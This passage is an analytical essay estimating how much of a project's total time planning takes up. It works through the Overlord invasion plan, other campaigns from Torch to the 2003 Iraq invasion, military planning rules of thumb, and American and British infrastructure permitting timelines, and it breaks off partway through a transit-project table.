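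COSSAC therefore wrote the plan in about six weeks, which was 9% of the time to the first sailing and 5% of the time to Germany's surrender. Even if the plan had been written instantly, the speed-up would have been at most 1.10 times for the first period and 1.06 times for the second. If planning is counted from COSSAC's first staff meeting on 17 April, it took 89 days, or 18% of the time to the first sailing.

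Most of the first 85 days went to waiting on institutions. The British drafted a directive for a mainly British staff by the end of February. The Americans amended it, and the Combined Chiefs approved the new version on 5 March. The British then suggested delaying the special staff because few American troops would be in Britain in 1943, and the argument continued through April. According to Harrison, the only basic change after more than a month of discussion was to stop planning for a landing in 1943. The Allies also argued over whether the directive should say "spring" of 1944, and settled on "as early as possible".

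COSSAC could not decide how large the attack would be until a conference in Washington in May settled how many ships it would get. SHAEF's *History of COSSAC* (1944), compiled at the headquarters that took over from COSSAC, dates the resulting instructions to 25 May. The instructions set a target date of 1 May 1944 for the invasion and a deadline of 1 August 1943 for the plan, which Morgan finished 17 days early.

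In June, Morgan had his British army planners examine a landing in the Pas-de-Calais, at the narrowest part of the Channel, while the Americans examined one near Caen in Normandy. The British planners took about two weeks to reject the Pas-de-Calais. It had four suitable beaches, with room for two divisions at most on the first day, and no port to supply a larger force. By the end of the month COSSAC had ruled out the other candidates and chosen Caen.

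Six weeks was enough partly because others had already done much of the work. From November 1942 an American and a British general had compared the coasts from the Netherlands to Brittany and found that only the Caen sector came close to meeting their requirements. Planners could also draw on the August 1942 raid on the French port of Dieppe, where the Allies tested tank-landing craft and a frontal attack on a port. Of the 6,100 men who set out, only 2,500 returned. Harrison thinks this experience of combat convinced planners that they had to concentrate the first assault.

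Harrison calls the outline "a plan for planning", because no commander could have issued orders from it. In those six weeks the planners chose only a place and a general scheme. Working out how to carry out the scheme took until the following May.

### What filled the preparation phase

Preparation had begun well before August 1943. According to an account in The Gazette, the British government's official journal, a skeleton staff had been working on the administrative side of a cross-Channel operation since May 1942, and its preparations were far advanced before the operational plan took shape. Because of this overlap, removing the whole planning phase would not have brought the invasion forward by 211 days.

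Much of the preparation consisted of moving people and supplies across the Atlantic. The United States had about 188,000 troops in Britain at the end of September 1942. After the Allies diverted men to North Africa that autumn, the number fell to 107,801 by the end of February 1943. Only one American division was in Britain until the autumn of 1943. About two divisions a month arrived after that. COSSAC expected 1.25 million American troops by March 1944.

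The Allies then had to get the troops ashore. Ordinary ships could not put tanks onto a defended beach, so the armies needed landing craft with ramps and flat bottoms. The main types for vehicles were the LCT (landing craft, tank) and the much larger, ocean-going LST (landing ship, tank). American shipyards built a record 106,000 tons of landing craft in February 1943, but output fell to about 60,000 tons a month by May because the Navy urgently needed the steel, engines and yards for convoy escorts. British yards were already at full capacity. In September COSSAC expected to be 164 LCTs short on the target date. It had also been short of 9,000 crew, and the British eventually filled the gap with Royal Marines.

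Until the armies captured a working port, they would have to land their supplies over open beaches. Morgan's plan relied on towing two artificial harbours, called Mulberries, across the Channel, but they were still being designed when he submitted it. Engineers tried several kinds of breakwater, and three prototypes of one kind broke apart in a half gale. Workers built some of the hollow concrete sections, each about six storeys high, in basins dug beside the water, because there were too few dry docks. By January 1944 SHAEF reported good hope of finishing in time, although the Allies still had to find 158 tugs to move about a million tons of equipment.

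The US Army set up an assault training centre in April 1943, but the first courses did not open until September, partly because the Army had to acquire hundreds of pieces of private property. Morgan also wanted soldiers who had already been in combat, and the Combined Chiefs agreed to bring seven divisions back from the Mediterranean, starting in November.

The Allies also had to defeat the German air force, which COSSAC had made a condition for landing. In December 1943 the head of the Royal Air Force said the bombing campaign was three months behind schedule. Harrison, in *Overlord Revised*, dates the German air force's defeat to early 1944 and calls certainty about that defeat the most important factor in the final decision to invade. An invasion planned more quickly and launched in the autumn of 1943 would have faced German fighters that the Allies had not yet beaten.

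Weather, tide and daylight limited the choice of dates further. COSSAC expected the wind to be light enough for landing craft on about 23 days in May, with two quiet spells of four days or more. It wanted the first troops to land about three hours before high water, and the navy wanted daylight. *Report No. 42*, held in Canada's national archives, describes the difficulty of predicting the weather as the overriding consideration in the supreme commander's final decision. Once the force was ready, it might have to wait days or weeks for better conditions.

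The season mattered more. The American chiefs considered 1 April the earliest date with suitable weather, so a force ready in January would have had to wait until spring.

### The larger assault and the move from May to June

COSSAC planned to land three divisions because it had been told to plan for the landing craft available. Many people thought three divisions were too few, and at a conference in Quebec in August 1943 the British prime minister, Winston Churchill, wanted an assault at least 25% stronger. Morgan had already asked for craft to carry an extra division, but his instructions still limited him to the craft allotted in May, and he had no authority to demand more.

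General Dwight Eisenhower, the newly appointed supreme commander, arrived in London on 14 January 1944. His commander for the ground assault, General Bernard Montgomery, had been briefed on the COSSAC plan on 3 January and had immediately objected to its narrow front. Within days the discussion had settled on five divisions landing across about 40 miles of coast, instead of three across 25. The Allied commanders issued a joint plan for the larger assault on 1 February, 29 days after Montgomery's briefing.

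The larger assault needed another 47 LSTs, 144 LCTs and 72 infantry landing craft. To gain another month's production of these craft, the planners proposed moving the target date from 1 May to 1 June. Eisenhower preferred the May date but accepted the delay. In *SHAEF Revises Plans for the Attack*, Pogue writes that the British also wanted a better chance that a Soviet offensive would have started by then. The American chiefs agreed to the postponement on 31 January. The main reason for the delay was thus the shortage of landing craft, which faster drafting in January would not have removed.

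The other source of craft was the Mediterranean, where the Allies were keeping ships for Anvil, a landing in southern France planned for the same time as Overlord. On 5 January, Eisenhower's chief of staff reported that Montgomery wanted to drop Anvil, but Eisenhower did not recommend cancelling it as a simultaneous attack until 21 March, 76 days later. Planners spent some of this time on calculations. The U.S. Naval Institute's *Planners Daunting Task* describes them working from early January to mid-February on how much the ships could carry and how many would be fit for use. A difference of five percentage points in the share of craft fit for use could decide whether the assault had enough.

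Faster calculation could have shortened that work, but the decision also depended on the fighting in Italy, and nobody could know in January how long that would last. The Allies had landed at Anzio, south of Rome, on 22 January, expecting the Germans to withdraw. The Germans counterattacked instead, which tied up the troops and ships intended for Anvil.

Meanwhile, detailed planning continued. The American assault army issued its plan on 25 February and the British army on 20 March. Planners also had to respond as the Germans strengthened the coast. Aerial photographs first showed obstacles on some beaches on 20 February, and engineers could not train properly to clear them until they knew what kinds the Germans were using. The planners moved the American parachute drop zones in late May, after intelligence officers reported a German division moving into the chosen area, so they could not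 have made that change months earlier, however fast they worked.

### Whether planning was hard or the forces were not ready

One explanation for the long planning period is that the problem was very hard. *The Plan of Attack* describes the Allied plan as probably the most complex in the history of warfare. In January 1944, after nearly three years of study, the Allies had still not decided how strong the assault should be or whether to attack by day or by night.

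But much of the difficulty came from missing information. In early 1943 planners wanted ten divisions for the assault, with four landing first, but could justify the figure only by a feeling that a smaller force would fail. Harrison explains that they could not judge the size of the job a year ahead because they did not know how many Germans would be there. So they based the size of the assault on the ships they expected to have. That calculation was also uncertain, because planners in London allowed 3,000 vehicles for each assault division and planners in Washington 4,380, and a single tank landing craft (LCT) could carry from three to 28 vehicles, depending on their type. Better analysis might have reconciled the estimates, but it could not have revealed where German divisions would be in June 1944.

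The speed of the planning also counts against difficulty as the main explanation. COSSAC wrote its outline in six weeks, and the commanders produced a larger version in about a month. Staffs planned other campaigns in days or weeks.

The lack of forces explains the slow start better. In March 1943 the British gave it as a reason for putting off a special staff, and the single American division in Britain that summer could not have carried out any version of the plan. But Harrison writes that by January 1944 the availability of troops was no longer a concern, while the state of planning was much less satisfactory. On that evidence, planning had fallen behind the build-up of the army.

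By then, planning had been held back largely by the lack of a commander. After July 1943 COSSAC could add little to the tactical plan, and Eisenhower and Montgomery had to start from where it had stopped. The question they settled in weeks had been open since the Quebec conference. If the Allies had appointed a commander in August, he could have asked for more landing craft five months earlier, and the invasion might have kept its May date. The time saved would have come from less institutional waiting, with very little from faster thinking.

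A rough estimate of the narrow share assumes that everything else had to wait for the 44 days spent on the outline and the 29 days spent on the larger plan. Together they make up 15% of the time to the first sailing, which limits the speed-up to 1.17 times. Adding the 48 days until the British army issued its plan would raise the share to 24%. Both shares are probably too high, because troops, ships and harbours were still on their way throughout. If the date depended only on landing craft, the true share was close to zero.

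### The Allied dispute over strategy

The Allies landed in France 14 months after the date Marshall had proposed in his plan of April 1942. The plan included Sledgehammer, an emergency landing in France in the autumn of 1942 if the Soviet Union was close to defeat or Germany close to collapse, and Roundup, the full invasion in 1943. Churchill reopened the question in June 1942, and the British chiefs refused to attempt Sledgehammer. President Roosevelt wanted American soldiers fighting Germany that year, so in July he and Churchill chose to invade North Africa instead.

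At Casablanca in January 1943, the Americans argued for attacking north-west Europe and the British for the Mediterranean. They agreed to invade Sicily next. In May they set a date for the cross-Channel attack, and in August they approved the outline plan. The Combined Chiefs declared the invasions of northern and southern France their supreme operations for 1944 only in December, 20 months after the argument began.

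Only part of this was institutional waiting, because the armies were fighting in the meantime. Pogue points out that the Mediterranean campaigns gave commanders time to develop new methods and train leaders. A 1942 survey of resources found that the Allies could not assemble enough force in England for an effective full-scale invasion that year, although the Americans might manage it by 1943. Without the dispute, they could therefore have invaded in 1943 at the earliest, instead of 1944, and only if they could also have overcome the German air force and submarines sooner.

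Faster analysis could have settled some of the disagreements. At Casablanca the Allies expected four American divisions to be ready for a cross-Channel attack by mid-August 1943 and fifteen by the end of the year, but they soon found these figures greatly exaggerated. Better shipping calculations would have shown earlier that a landing in 1943 was unlikely, but they would not have shortened the delay.

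The British and Americans also disagreed about how Germany would react. The British thought that fighting in Italy would draw German divisions away from France, and their army chief doubted that an invasion would be possible before 1945 or 1946 without this diversion. The Americans thought that small Mediterranean campaigns would draw off few Germans and use up the forces needed for France. Harrison reports in *OVERLORD in the Balance* that the Combined Chiefs left Washington in May 1943 regarding many of their decisions as tentative, because events in Russia and the Mediterranean might change them. Analysts could have set out the possibilities faster, but the chiefs would still have had to wait for some of the evidence.

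The two sides also distrusted each other's numbers. When British planners asked in May 1943 for 8,500 landing ships and craft, the American chiefs suspected that they had chosen an impossible figure as an excuse not to invade, although American officers in London had agreed to the ten-division assault on which the figure was based. COSSAC's outline met similar suspicion because it made success conditional on the Germans having no more than twelve mobile divisions in reserve in France and the Low Countries. Stalin later asked what would happen if there were thirteen. Faster or more precise calculation would have helped little if the other side took the result for a negotiating position.

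The dispute also affected the supply of ships. In May 1943 the American chiefs wanted a firm British commitment, so they argued for an invasion small enough to use only the landing craft already on order, and they avoided discussing whether to build more. The Allies settled on 4,504 ships and craft, which proved too few. If they had agreed on strategy sooner, they might have ordered more craft sooner, but the shipyards would still have had to choose between landing craft and convoy escorts in the spring of 1943, when German submarines were sinking merchant ships at a near-record rate.

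## Planning time in other campaigns and in military doctrine

Overlord was exceptionally large, and the Allies argued about it for almost two years, so other campaigns may have divided their time differently. The table compares five that went ahead and one landing that its commanders cancelled.

Operation Torch was the American and British invasion of French North Africa in 1942. In Operation Market Garden in 1944, paratroopers tried to seize Dutch bridges so that British tanks could cross the Rhine. Bluehearts and Inchon were plans to land behind the North Korean army in 1950, but only Inchon was carried out. Desert Storm drove the Iraqi army out of Kuwait in 1991, and the invasion of Iraq in 2003 overthrew Saddam Hussein.

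The broad share here counts all the time before the first fighting. By this measure, Overlord's share was 59%. Counting only the time before the first movement would give odd results, because at Inchon and in both wars against Iraq some troops were moving before the plan had final approval.

| Campaign | Planning begins | Approval | Movement begins | Fighting begins | End | Broad share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
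| Torch | 25 July 1942 | 5 September 1942 | Late October 1942 | 8 November 1942 | 13 May 1943 | 106 of 292 days (36%) |
| Market Garden | 10 September 1944 | 10 September 1944 | 17 September 1944 | 17 September 1944 | 26 September 1944 | 7 of 16 days (44%) |
| Bluehearts | 4 July 1950 | None | None | None (planned for 22 July) | Cancelled by 10 July 1950 | None |
| Inchon | 10 July 1950 | 9 September 1950 | Mid-August 1950 | 15 September 1950 | 1 October 1950 | 67 of 83 days (81%) |
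| Desert Storm | 18 September 1990 | 31 October 1990 | August 1990 (first corps), November (second) | 17 January 1991 | 28 February 1991 | 121 of 163 days (74%) |
| Iraq | 21 November 2001 | 31 October 2002 (plan issued) | By July 2002 (first brigade) | 19 March 2003 | 1 May 2003 | 483 of 526 days (92%) |

Some of these shares depend heavily on the end date chosen. Torch is counted here as ending with the Axis surrender in Tunisia, because its commander, Eisenhower, had orders to win control of all North Africa. Ending it when French resistance in Morocco and Algeria stopped, after three days, would raise the share from 36% to 97%. For Iraq, CSBA's *Operation Iraqi Freedom*, an early assessment by a Washington think tank, ends the campaign when President George W. Bush declared it complete. If the war is counted as lasting until the last American troops left in December 2011, the share falls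 from 92% to 13%.

Faster fighting also raises planning's share of the total time. *Army's race to Baghdad exposes risks in battle plan* (Government Executive, 2003) reports that an officer about to advance on Baghdad said his forces would move in days a distance that had taken months in the Second World War. If the fighting in Iraq had lasted as long as Torch's 186 days, the same 483 days of planning would have made up 72% of the total.

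### Whether a finished plan would have brought the attack forward

Planning was shortest for Market Garden, where the forces were already in place. Torch, Inchon and Desert Storm took two to four months to reach the first fighting, and each needed troops or ships from far away. The invasion of Iraq took sixteen months, for reasons that had much to do with politics. Suppose that in each case a complete plan had been ready on the day planning began.

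Even with a finished plan, the Allies would have been short of ships for Torch. The heads of the US Army and Navy advised that the earliest practicable date was 7 November, and the landings came one day later. *Strategic Planning*, the US Army's history of the decision, says their estimate depended mainly on how long it would take to convert ocean liners into assault transports. Planners spent several weeks looking for a plan that did not need the liners. One version, dated 21 August, dropped the landing at Casablanca on the Atlantic coast and set the attack for 15 October. If the Allies had adopted it at once, they might have saved 24 days, or 8% of the campaign. But Eisenhower thought the forces in that version were too small for his mission, and the War Department's planners wanted Casablanca as a supply port with a direct route from the United States.

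The Allies took six weeks to agree on where to land. The British wanted to land far to the east to reach Tunisia before the Germans. The Americans worried that Spain might help Germany close the Strait of Gibraltar behind them. The Allies could not have determined for certain what Spain would do, even with better analysis. They also had to wait until 4 September for the US Navy to report which ships it could provide. Roosevelt and Churchill settled the rest by cable.

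Market Garden could start within a week because the airborne divisions were resting in England and the British Second Army was already at the Dutch border. Supplies still affected the date. On 11 September, Field Marshal Montgomery protested that he could not attack before the 23rd, and perhaps not before the 26th, without priority over other offensives. Eisenhower promised him a thousand tons a day by air and truck, and Montgomery moved the attack up to the 17th. A finished plan could therefore have saved at most seven days, and fewer if the supplies took several days to arrive.

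A finished plan would probably not have made the Inchon landing any earlier, because the troops were not ready. On 10 July, Marine officers told General Douglas MacArthur, the American commander in the Far East, that the 1st Marine Division could be ready by September. The division had only 30% of its authorized strength before the war. According to a history by the Naval History and Heritage Command, it became available because the president decided on 19 July to call up Marine reservists. Most of its troops reached Japan between 28 August and 6 September. The other division in the landing, the 7th Infantry, was 9,117 men short in late July, and MacArthur filled it partly with more than 8,600 South Korean civilians, few of whom spoke English. The tides at Inchon allowed a landing on only a few days each month, so a force that was not ready in mid-September would have had to wait until October.

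Getting approval for Inchon took a long time but does not seem to have delayed the landing. The Joint Chiefs of Staff attached conditions on 28 August, asked MacArthur on 7 September to reconsider the whole operation, and approved it only a week before the landing. MacArthur kept loading ships in the meantime, according to the Army's history, *The Breakthrough at Inchon*.

MacArthur cancelled Bluehearts because the troops in Korea could not stop the North Korean advance, and he needed the operation's landing force at the front. Faster planning would not have freed that force. A naval staff's study of the beaches near Seoul, done for Bluehearts, later became the basis for planning Inchon.

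Desert Storm is the strongest example of planning causing delay. General Norman Schwarzkopf, the American commander, gave four Army planners a rough concept for a ground attack on 18 September 1990. On 6 October they showed him a plan that used only the corps already in Saudi Arabia and looked likely to result in many deaths. Nobody was comfortable with it, and officials in Washington told Schwarzkopf's staff to develop it further and ask for more troops if necessary. The planners then worked out a much wider flanking movement with two corps. On 22 October General Colin Powell, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, agreed to support sending the second corps. President George H. W. Bush approved it on 31 October. His advisers told him that the build-up would last until 15 January, and the air attack began on 17 January.

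If the two-corps plan had been ready on 18 September, Powell could have backed it 34 days earlier. If every later step had also happened 34 days earlier, the 163 days would have been shortened by 21%, a speed-up of 1.26. The true figure is probably lower, partly because some of the planning depended on physical learning. Maps were scarce, so the planners drove and walked over parts of the desert, and the corps tested whether heavy vehicles could cross it. In September the Americans were also still shipping the first corps. Politics might also have delayed an earlier request, since Bush was waiting to see whether sanctions would work and kept his decision secret until after the November elections.

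The United States already had a war plan for Iraq when it began planning the 2003 invasion. The National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington, dates the president's order to 21 November 2001. Five days later, Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld and General Tommy Franks, who would command the invasion, met to review the existing plan, and they had it rewritten over the following year. *Full Operational Battle Plan 1003V*, an entry in the online encyclopedia SourceWatch, dates the new version's release within the military to 31 October 2002, 139 days before the invasion. In those months, the United Nations passed a resolution on Iraq and sent in weapons inspectors.

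From the summer of 2002, American aircraft also attacked 391 targets in southern Iraq to weaken its defences, as Inside Defense reported. Even with a complete plan in November 2001, that work and the political steps would still have been necessary, and the plan would soon have needed changes. Stout (2014), in *(W)Archives*, describes how the Turkish parliament refused to let an American division cross into northern Iraq, and how an air strike meant to kill Saddam Hussein upset the planned order of the opening attacks. It is hard to judge how much of the first year was spent waiting for planners because, as Thieme (2023) notes in *OPLAN 1003V*, historians have studied the political decision and the later insurgency much more closely than the operational planning.

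### The one-third/two-thirds rule

An army plans at several levels, and each level depends on the one above. A battalion cannot finish its orders until it has its brigade's, and the brigade needs the division's. US Army doctrine therefore has a rule of thumb that a headquarters should use one third of the available time for its own planning and leave two thirds to its subordinates.

Suppose a division has 72 hours before an attack and issues its order after 24. A brigade then spends 16 of the remaining 48 hours planning, and a battalion spends about 11 of the 32 after that. The companies that will do the fighting get the last 21 hours or so to plan, rehearse and move into position. Even when every headquarters keeps to the one-third rule, three levels of planning use up 70% of the time.

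Subordinates can start preparing before the full order arrives. A headquarters can send a short warning order so that troops start moving supplies and checking vehicles. It can also let subordinate staffs plan alongside its own. According to the 3rd Infantry Division's review of the 2003 invasion, posted by StrategyPage, the division joined the planning in July 2002, while the corps above it was still refining the plan. Overlapping the work in this way can cause rework, as it does in construction.

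The Torch planners had about two months after the agreement of 5 September to complete their tactical plans and mount the expedition, so they had to overlap nearly all the work and start before the outline plan was settled. Later experience in the war suggested that such an expedition took three to five months from the time commanders had their directives. *Tactical Plans and Political Preparations*, the Army's account of the planning, describes the result as "a dizzying confusion". On 20 August General George Patton returned to Washington with instructions to plan an attack on Oran instead of Casablanca. The War Department soon replaced those instructions, and he did not have a firm objective until September. The Army had a doctrine for planning operations with the Navy but, according to GPO, the US government's publishing office, virtually ignored it from the start.

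Observers at the Army's combat training centres, where brigades fight mock battles, have often reported that headquarters use more than their third of the available time. Battalions and companies then have to plan in a hurry and skip rehearsals. The mock battles start on a fixed date, so a slow staff leaves its subordinates less time to prepare but doesn't delay the attack. By the same reasoning, a faster staff would give them more time to prepare without bringing the attack forward. Gustafson made a similar point about computers, that people use extra speed to do more work in the same time.

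For the much larger operation at Inchon, MacArthur's forces had 68 days, counting both the first and last, compared with the 160 that Army doctrine then allowed for a landing (Bonura, Padilla and Lee, *The Importance of Professionalism*).

| Use of the 68 days | Days | Share |
|---|---|---|
| MacArthur's headquarters prepares and issues its plan | 34 | 50% |
| The Joint Chiefs deliberate | 11 | 16% |
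| The 1st Marine Division plans and prepares | 23 | 34% |

The division got one third of the time instead of the two thirds set by the rule. Its staff took only 12 days to write its orders, leaving four days to distribute them before the ships sailed. The main order was two pages long with 84 pages of annexes, and a separate order on supplies and administration ran to 61 more. A planning staff of 23 did most of this work aboard a crowded command ship short of desks and typewriters. Bonura and colleagues attribute the speed partly to a naval staff on the same ship, which had already studied the beaches and used the same landing manual as the Marines.

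The example shows how much planners can shorten a schedule when they have to. The 160 days in the doctrine therefore allowed time for orderly work, and are a poor measure of how long the thinking must take.

### The air tasking cycle

Air forces plan continuously, because aircraft fly every day. In the American system, an air tasking order specifies what each unit will attack or support that day, with which aircraft and at what time. Staff members choose targets, match weapons and aircraft to them, write the order and send it out. The cycle commonly takes about 72 hours from the commander's guidance to the start of the flying day. So while crews fly today's order, one team is finishing tomorrow's and another is choosing targets for the day after.

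A single order has a planning share of 75%, because three days of planning precede one day of flying. But staffs prepare later orders while aircraft fly earlier ones, so only the first order's preparation delays the campaign. A campaign with L days of preparation for each order and N days of flying therefore lasts L + N days, and instant planning would give a speed-up of (L + N)/N. With three days of preparation and the 42 days of Desert Storm's air and ground attack, the limit is 1.07. Staffs had months before the first attack to write the opening orders, so the real saving would have been close to zero.

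Faster planning would still be useful because each order would be based on newer information. A mobile missile launcher may have moved before the end of a three-day cycle, so air forces hold some aircraft back for targets that appear at short notice. If newer information helped aircraft destroy more targets per day, the campaign could end sooner than the formula allows.

### Hasty planning and Market Garden

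Market Garden is the usual example of a campaign that failed because of hasty planning. British tanks did not reach Arnhem, the farthest bridge, in time to relieve the division that had landed there. The planners had seven days, whereas most earlier airborne operations had taken weeks or months of planning and special training.

Several weaknesses in the plan look like results of haste. The drop zones at Arnhem were six to eight miles from the bridge and all on one side of the river. The available aircraft could carry only about half of the three divisions in one lift. Two German armoured divisions, the 9th and 10th SS Panzer, were refitting nearby. *Arnhem*, a Royal Air Force study (third edition, 2024), describes the operation as reputedly "the clearest possible example of intelligence failure".

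But commanders knew about all three problems before the drop. Dutch resistance reports had mentioned battered armoured formations in the area by 10 September, and a few days later Eisenhower's intelligence staff identified at least one of the divisions. His chief of staff, General Walter Bedell Smith, went to Montgomery and proposed either landing a second division at Arnhem or moving one of the American divisions there. By Smith's account, Montgomery ridiculed the idea.

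The divisional commanders had asked for more than one flight on the first day. General Lewis Brereton, who led the Allied airborne army, sided with the air transport commanders, who said crews needed rest and aircraft needed repairs. They expected to deliver everyone by the third day. Further planning showed it would take four days, but Brereton kept to one flight a day. At Arnhem, the British division had wanted to land close to the bridge on both sides of the river, but settled for more distant sites because of anti-aircraft guns and boggy ground. The Army's history, *Operation MARKET-GARDEN*, concludes that planners could hardly have known for certain whether the distance was a greater danger than the guns and the ground.

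Many of these judgements about risk were too optimistic, even though the people making them had most of the relevant facts. The British airborne corps believed the Germans had no more than 50 to 100 tanks in the Netherlands, and thought the ground column might cover the 99 miles to the Zuider Zee in two to five days. Another month of planning might have changed some minds, and it would also have allowed rehearsals, which faster thinking cannot replace.

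Montgomery warned that any delay would let the Germans organize their defences. According to the Army's history, if the attack had come two weeks earlier, the Allies would have found the Germans much as they expected. From 9 to 14 September a German intelligence officer was already predicting a British offensive, probably towards Nijmegen and Arnhem. A delay might have helped the Allies in one way, though, by giving the two armoured divisions more time to leave. On 9 September the German commander had ordered one to continue into Germany and the other to prepare to move to Aachen, but only small parts of them had left when the paratroopers landed.

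A staff that could do a month's analysis in a day would not have had to choose between a careful plan and an early attack. It could have compared more drop zones, or shown Brereton on the first day of planning that his flights would take four days. But Brereton's response when he did find out suggests that better analysis might not have changed the plan.

The invasion of Iraq shows that long planning can also leave serious gaps. The National Security Archive (2010) reports that Rumsfeld's instructions in November 2001 already called for a provisional government to replace Saddam Hussein's. Yet sixteen months later, according to the Army's history of the occupation, *ON POINT II*, none of the main war plans clearly stated which organization would form the core of the headquarters responsible for reconstruction.

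### Limits of the comparison

Five completed campaigns are too few to give a reliable average, and these five are included because they are famous. All were large American or Allied offensives, and several involved landing on a hostile coast or dropping troops behind enemy lines, which requires unusually detailed plans. A sample of ordinary attacks by divisions already at the front might give very different shares.

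A table of famous campaigns also omits most of the plans that armies make. In the two months or so before Market Garden, Allied staffs considered eighteen airborne operations. Five reached detailed planning and three came close to launch, but most were abandoned because ground troops were about to overrun the objectives first. One of the abandoned plans, Comet, aimed at the same Dutch river crossings with fewer troops, and Market Garden was largely an enlarged version of it. Market Garden's seven days of planning therefore built on earlier work that the table does not count.

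Historians choose the date when planning began, and some choices change its share of the total time a lot. If Market Garden's planning is dated from mid-July, when Eisenhower first asked for an ambitious airborne plan, its broad share doubles from 44% to 88%. Dating Desert Storm's planning from 4 August, when Schwarzkopf first raised the possibility of an attack, increases its share only from 74% to 80%. For Iraq, Government Executive traces the battle plan to a conversation over beers among a handful of Army majors nearly 17 months before the invasion, which would be around the time of the president's order or slightly earlier.

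Approval dates are uncertain too. Bonura and colleagues date the authorization for Inchon to 23 August, more than two weeks before the final message from the Joint Chiefs.

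## Infrastructure records: years before construction and years of construction

The governments behind the Manhattan Project and Overlord could put them ahead of almost everything else. A state building a highway in peacetime usually has to consult the public, study the environmental effects, find the money and buy the land before construction starts.

The US Federal Highway Administration (FHWA), which oversees federal spending on roads, has estimated how long each phase takes for a major new highway with significant environmental effects. Siggerud (2002) presented the estimate to the Senate for the GAO in *Highway Infrastructure*. The Congressional Research Service's 2011 report to Congress, *Accelerating Highway and Transit Project Delivery*, includes both this estimate and one from the American Association of State Highway and Transportation Officials (AASHTO).

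| Phase | FHWA (years) | AASHTO (years) |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | 4–5 | 2–3 |
| Preliminary design and environmental review | 1–5 | 4–6 |
| Final design | 2–3, including land and utilities | 2–3 |
| Buying land and moving utilities | Included above | 1–2 |
| Construction | 2–6 | 2–3 |
| Total | 9–19 | 11–17 |

In FHWA's shortest case, construction takes two of the nine years, so the broad planning share is 78%. In its longest case, construction takes six of 19 years, and the share is 68%. With AASHTO's figures, the share is about 82% in both cases. A road with FHWA's longest preparation and shortest construction would have a share of 87%, and one with its shortest preparation and longest construction would have a share of 54%.

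Neither federal nor state governments kept central records of how long road projects took, so FHWA relied on the professional judgement of its staff and several state transport departments. The estimate also covers only about 3% of federally funded road projects. Most of the others repair or rebuild existing roads, and they typically go from planning to construction within a year.

The GAO also examined six new roads that three states finished between mid-1999 and mid-2002. It could not find out how long the planning phase lasted for any of them, so the shares below start with preliminary design.

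| Road | Cost | Before construction | Construction | Broad share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State Route 168, California | $29.9 million | 7 years 1 month | 2 years 3 months | 76% |
| State Route 198, California | $42.9 million | 10 years 9 months | 3 years 6 months | 75% |
| Fort Green/Ona Road, Florida | $1.7 million | 6 years 9 months | 1 year 6 months | 82% |
| State Road 115, Florida | $2.2 million | 4 years 1 month | 2 years 6 months | 62% |
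| State Highway 146, Texas | $16.7 million | 6 years 10 months | 2 years 10 months | 71% |
| U.S. Highway 290, Texas | $50.1 million | 12 years 2 months | 3 years 1 month | 80% |

Construction had not yet begun for 75% of the six roads' combined time. Adding the four or five years of planning that FHWA estimates for each road would raise that to 82 or 83%. Size explains little of the delay. The project with the highest broad share paved a two-lane dirt road in Florida for $1.7 million.

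### Measured times for reviews, grid connections and British projects

Since 1969 the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) has required US agencies to study the environmental effects of a project before they fund or approve it. The most detailed kind of study is an environmental impact statement. *Environmental Impact Statement Timelines (2010-2024)* (2025), from the White House Council on Environmental Quality, covers 1,903 of these statements. The median statement finished in 2024 took 2.2 years from the public notice that opens a review, down from 3.6 years in 2019. Agencies finished 118 of the 1,903 within a year, but 15 took between 13 and 14 years.

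Highways have been slower than the typical project. According to GAO's *Highway Projects* (2012), the 32 environmental impact statements that FHWA signed in fiscal year 2009 took an average of 83 months from the opening notice to the formal decision. That is almost two years more than FHWA had allowed for the whole phase in its longest case. Using 83 months in that case would lengthen the project to about 21 years and reduce construction's share of the total time from 32% to 29%.

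These figures measure elapsed time, not continuous work. The Council on Environmental Quality warns that an agency, an applicant or Congress may have paused a review. The council could not subtract these pauses because agencies had not tracked them consistently. The median gap between the final statement and the decision was 2.8 months, although the rules required a wait of only 30 days. The analysis was complete when the final statement was issued, so most of the gap was institutional waiting.

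An agency's leaders can shorten the wait between finished analysis and approval if they want to. Under President Joe Biden, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission took an average of 178 days to approve a gas pipeline after its staff finished the environmental documents. The average fell to 102 days under President Donald Trump, up to December 2025. The research firm ClearView calculated these figures, which appear in E&E News' *Mixed results for Trump’s fossil energy permitting sprint*.

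A new power plant in the United States also needs permission to connect to the grid. The grid operator first studies whether the plant would overload existing lines and what upgrades it would need. According to Interconnection.fyi's *Queues Are Healing* (2026), plants that began operating in the first half of 2026 had waited a median of 4.8 years since joining the connection queue, down from 5.5 years in an earlier period. But PV Tech's *80% of energy projects withdraw from ‘inefficient’ US grid queues* (2025) reports a Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory study in which the average connection process became 70% longer between 2010 and 2023.

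The 4.8-year figure includes construction, because it runs until the plant starts selling power, so it cannot be used as a broad planning share. It also excludes plants that were never built. According to the Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's *Queued Up* (2025), only 13% of the capacity that joined the queues between 2000 and 2019 was operating by the end of 2024, and developers had withdrawn 77%. Federal regulators have since changed how the queues work, but in *Queued Up* (2026) the laboratory still considered it too early to measure the effect.

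The most quoted comparison for Britain comes from the consulting firm BCG, which found that British projects spend 65 months in the phases before construction, compared with an average of 50 months in peer countries. BCG's database holds 2,300 projects from 16 countries, but its text does not give the number of British projects used to calculate the 65 months. British rail projects took 50% longer than average before construction, and roads, hospitals and similar buildings took 25% longer. BCG also cites government figures showing that the delivery time of nationally significant infrastructure projects, a legal category of large British schemes, rose by 65% between 2012 and 2021. BCG attributes much of the increase to the steps that developers must complete before they can formally apply for consent.

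BCG calls Britain the slowest of its peer group before construction, but by its own figures French roads take 40% longer than average at that stage and British roads 25% longer. French roads still cost the least per lane-kilometre in the group. Britain is not the slowest in total duration either. BCG has the typical British project taking longer than 65% of similar projects. KHL's *How do infrastructure project cost and timelines compare across nations?*, a trade-press summary of BCG's report, gives 71% for Germany and 43% for the United States.

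### Transit projects with formal approval gates

The time before construction is easier to divide up when a project needs formal permission to move from one phase to the next. Around 2011, American cities that wanted federal money for a major rail or bus line needed such permission at several points. A city first compared routes and types of transport in an "alternatives analysis" and chose a route and type. The Federal Transit Administration then had to approve its entry into preliminary engineering, when engineers refined the project and completed the environmental review. A second approval allowed final design, which produced the construction drawings and could include buying land. The agency had to give Congress 60 days' notice before signing the funding agreement.

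The GAO found complete dates for only nine of the 40 projects that had received such an agreement since 1997. The Congressional Research Service lists how many months each of those nine spent in each phase.

| Phase | Shortest | Longest | Share of all months, nine projects |
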